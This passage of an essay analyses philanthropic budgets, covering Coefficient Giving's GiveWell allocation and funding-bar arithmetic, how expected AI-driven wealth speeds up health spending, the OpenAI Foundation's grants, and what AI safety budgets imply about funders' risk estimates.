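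The exchange rate between the two scales had changed seven months earlier. In Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2026* (2025), staff reported that they and GiveWell had again compared samples of each other's grants, and that GiveWell was much more sceptical of policy and research grants than they were. They split the difference, which raised the correction factor from 1.18 to 1.6. They also raised their estimate of the share of GiveWell's benefit that comes through health from 50% to 77%. Together the changes raised the estimated value of GiveWell's grants by 44%, which the foundation called the more important of its two reasons for thinking that GiveWell's next grant was as good as its own. The bar had already fallen from 2,100x to 2,000x, as Good Ventures' assets had grown by about half since the end of 2023.

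Here the foundation applied the models' rule by estimating how much good the next dollar would do in two places and moving money towards the place with the higher estimate. Berger writes that the foundation equalises returns "within and sometimes across cause areas" but still faces zero-sum choices between worldviews. It has not published a similar comparison of GiveWell's next dollar with the next dollar for AI safety, a comparison that would depend on the level of AI risk. It doesn't need one because it keeps separate budgets.

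GiveWell's recent growth offers a rough check on how fast returns fall. According to GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026), it granted $418 million in 2025 and expected to approach or exceed $1 billion in 2026, while its funding bar fell from 8 to 6 times its benchmark. If the whole increase came from moving down a fixed curve, η would be about 0.33, a much flatter curve than Karnofsky's guess implies. But the increase can't all have come from that, because GiveWell's research team had grown from 38 to 79 people in two years, it was looking for larger grants, and cuts in government aid had opened new funding gaps. GiveWell attributes only about $90 million of the year's grants to the lower bar.

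### How AI wealth raises health budgets

The largest reason for the July increase was money that was expected but had not yet arrived. Suppose a health funder has $2 billion to spend over two years and is the only funder in its field. Returns fall as spending rises, so it does best by spending $1 billion each year. It then learns that other donors will bring $2 billion next year. It should now spend its whole $2 billion this year, double what it had planned, so that the field gets $2 billion in both years.

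Coefficient Giving knows that if the new money doesn't come, the field will have nothing in the second year. *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) describes the expected sum as the product of three uncertain numbers: the value of very volatile assets, the share that will soon go to philanthropy, and the share of that which will go to global health and wellbeing. With invented figures, $500 billion × 10% × 20% is $10 billion. If each number is half as large, the product is $1.25 billion. The foundation thinks the total is as likely to be far above its expectation as to be low or zero.

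In July it described the increase as a one-off surge. In November it committed a further $3.5 billion for 2027 and 2028, an average of $1.75 billion a year, so the increase is no longer a one-off.

Coefficient Giving doesn't name the volatile assets, but elsewhere it expects the AI boom to produce a surge of new giving. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, estimated the next wave of AI safety money at $40 billion a year and tied it to the stock market listings of two companies. Anthropic has since listed.

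Coefficient Giving sometimes invests in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies to support their safety work. It will pass any shares it receives directly to the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bednets, according to the foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). The policy is meant to keep Coefficient Giving's advice on AI policy free of a financial interest. The shares won't produce cash for some time, and nobody knows what they will be worth.

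A higher risk of catastrophe would also be a reason to spend health money sooner. If there is a 10% chance of extinction within ten years, $1 billion set aside for year ten loses a tenth of its expected value, as do the years a saved child would live after that. Coefficient Giving instead argued for spending sooner because AI could go well enough to make donors, and perhaps everyone, rich.

### Other givers

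The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, could become a larger funder than any of these. Its stake in the company was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, and it gave away about $41 million that year, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026) reports that in the previous eight months the foundation approved $1 billion in grants, equal to 0.6% of the stake, and paid out several hundred million dollars.

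The OpenAI Foundation explains its giving in terms of benefits and near-term harms. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, Taylor (2026), who chairs the board, promised at least $1 billion over a year for life sciences, jobs, community programmes and "AI resilience", as part of an earlier $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and resilience. Zaremba, the OpenAI co-founder who runs the resilience programme, writes in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the first $100 million went to life sciences.

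That programme begins with engineered pandemics, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people. The Chinese version of the OpenAI Foundation's post *Resilience in the age of AI* explains that these four areas combine serious near-term risk with the potential for direct impact. It says OpenAI's early team thought a good outcome depended mainly on solving alignment, which the foundation still considers essential but now sees as only part of what is needed. A funder that chooses causes by near-term risk has less use for an estimate of risk through 2100. A tenfold change in that estimate might still move money towards model safety, the area concerned with human control, but the foundation has not said what figure would prompt this.

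Much of the rest of the money for AI safety depends on the AI industry too. *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) counts the OpenAI Foundation and employees of the leading AI companies among the exposed funders. Chen suspects that Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, whose money supports the Survival and Flourishing Fund, are also heavily invested in AI. Chen asked a strategy meeting how likely the leading AI companies are to lose around 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter passed on an AI model's answer of 10% but would have guessed higher. Another suggested that a crash might not matter so much, because safety funding would be worth less if AI had stalled.

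### Inferring beliefs from budgets

If that commenter is right, safety budgets and perceived danger would rise and fall together even if no funder consulted a risk estimate. Rapid AI progress makes AI shares more valuable, which gives donors more to spend, and it also makes people expect powerful AI sooner. Higher safety spending during a boom is therefore weak evidence that funders have raised their risk estimates. It would be much stronger evidence during a crash, when donors have less to spend.

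A funder's AI spending does imply a minimum risk estimate. If the funder counts only people alive now and thinks $1 billion removes 1% of the risk, AI grants meet the $100 health bar at any near-term extinction risk above about 0.3%. Spending that $1 billion is therefore consistent with believing the risk is 1% or 50%. A funder limited by staff time also won't necessarily spend more if it believes the higher figure.

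Single large grants also make the annual totals uneven. The $1 billion for 2026 includes $160 million for Resolution, a new research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. That is nearly as much as the whole AI total for 2024. The $1 billion may also include money for later years, since the recent awards to Redwood Research (over $70 million) and Epoch AI ($68 million) cover two and three years respectively. Commitments therefore overstate how fast the field's spending is growing.

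A budget does not have to reflect a single belief. Berger and Otis Reid, who leads the global health side, agreed on the $1 billion for GiveWell although they expect transformative AI at different times. Berger thought worldview diversification was a modest further reason to make the grant, while Reid thought the comparison of funding bars already accounted for it.
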